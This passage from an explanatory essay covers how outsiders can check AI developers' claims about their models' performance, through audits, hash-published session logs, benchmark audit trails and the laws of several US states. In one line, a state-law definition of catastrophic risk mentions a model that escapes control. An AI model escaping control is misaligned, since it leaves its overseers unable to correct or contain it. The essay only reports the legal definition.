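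Secure hardware is faster, but it is vulnerable to whoever has the machine, often the developer. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from several manufacturers' secure processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the computer's memory. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of confidence in an audit, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the developer. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

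Even a perfect proof would establish only that a particular model gave particular answers and that a particular program scored them. It wouldn't show that the tasks were well chosen, that the definition of success was sensible or that a model judge's verdicts were right. A developer could also run ten tests, produce a valid proof for each and publish only the best result, unless it had named the test in advance.

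A simpler technique would be more useful for a success rate based on real work. The developer could publish a hash of its session log every day, without revealing the log. An auditor who later received the log could confirm that nobody had deleted or edited a session since that day.

### Who pays, and who can publish

An evaluator with full access may still not be independent. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers give outsiders private information, they usually do so under individual contracts that the public can't see, and can strongly influence what the outsiders assess and publish. A developer that pays for the evaluation can also look for a lenient evaluator.

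To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in expanding the market for audits. The risk they describe is familiar from financial auditing, though, where companies also pay the people who check their accounts.

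Control over publication may matter more than payment. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. A developer that uses such a veto can create the same bias as a drug company that hides its failed trials. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

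Redactions can still remove the most important part of an evaluator's report, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Readers couldn't check the reasoning, so they had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is independent. Brundage and colleagues would accept redacted public reports as long as the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full version.

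Developers have good reasons to keep session logs and tests secret, since the logs contain unreleased research, security details and employees' private remarks, and a test soon becomes useless once it is published. These reasons don't apply to the number of sessions, the number the developer excluded or how often the judge disagreed with people. Evaluators could also see the contents of the sessions under strict conditions, as financial auditors and security testers already do with companies' confidential material.

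The argument from cost is weaker. If experts charged $200 an hour and spent an hour on each session, grading 280 sessions would cost $56,000, which is little for a company that trains leading AI models. The staff time needed to prepare the logs and answer questions could cost more. A full review also takes time. METR needed about two months from the start of its official review to publication, and a new model may come out in that time. A developer could solve this problem by having an evaluator check its grading process at regular intervals instead of auditing every figure.

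### An audit trail with every score

A developer can also publish much of the necessary information itself. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany each score and explain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed;
- what the tests require that the task descriptions don't mention;
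- what the benchmark's makers did to check for leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- what the model scores on the cleaner tasks alone, if some are better than others.

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, didn't publish a verdict for each task, so other developers can't calculate their models' scores on the tasks that OpenAI considered sound.

Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them, and it gave no scores for other companies' models. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also announced results on their private benchmarks.

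Open-ended sessions have no hidden test requirements to disclose, so their audit trail would need different contents. The developer could publish the judge's instructions, the judge's error rates on a sample graded by people, and the number of sessions at each stage of selection. Outsiders would still have to trust these figures, but an auditor would know exactly what to check, and a false entry would be harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

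### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

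New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and imposes very similar duties. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may redact it to protect things such as trade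 secrets and security.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, such as following its own safety plan. This check is closer to NASA's independent review of critical software than to an audit of a published success rate.

All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its plan. They define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves particular dangers such as biological weapons or a model that escapes control. An ordinary capability claim, such as a misleading success rate on coding tasks, would fall outside these rules unless the developer used it to support a claim about such a risk.

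Three proposals pending in Congress in early December, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, concern dangerous models, not the accuracy of the success rates in a product announcement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, also included independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The White House SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, but those audits are also for safety (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

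General laws against deceptive advertising apply to AI companies. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent tests in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, and alleged that Workado had built it to classify academic writing. Outsiders could check Workado's claim by running the tool on new texts, but a regulator that doubted a success rate from a developer's internal sessions would first have to obtain those sessions.
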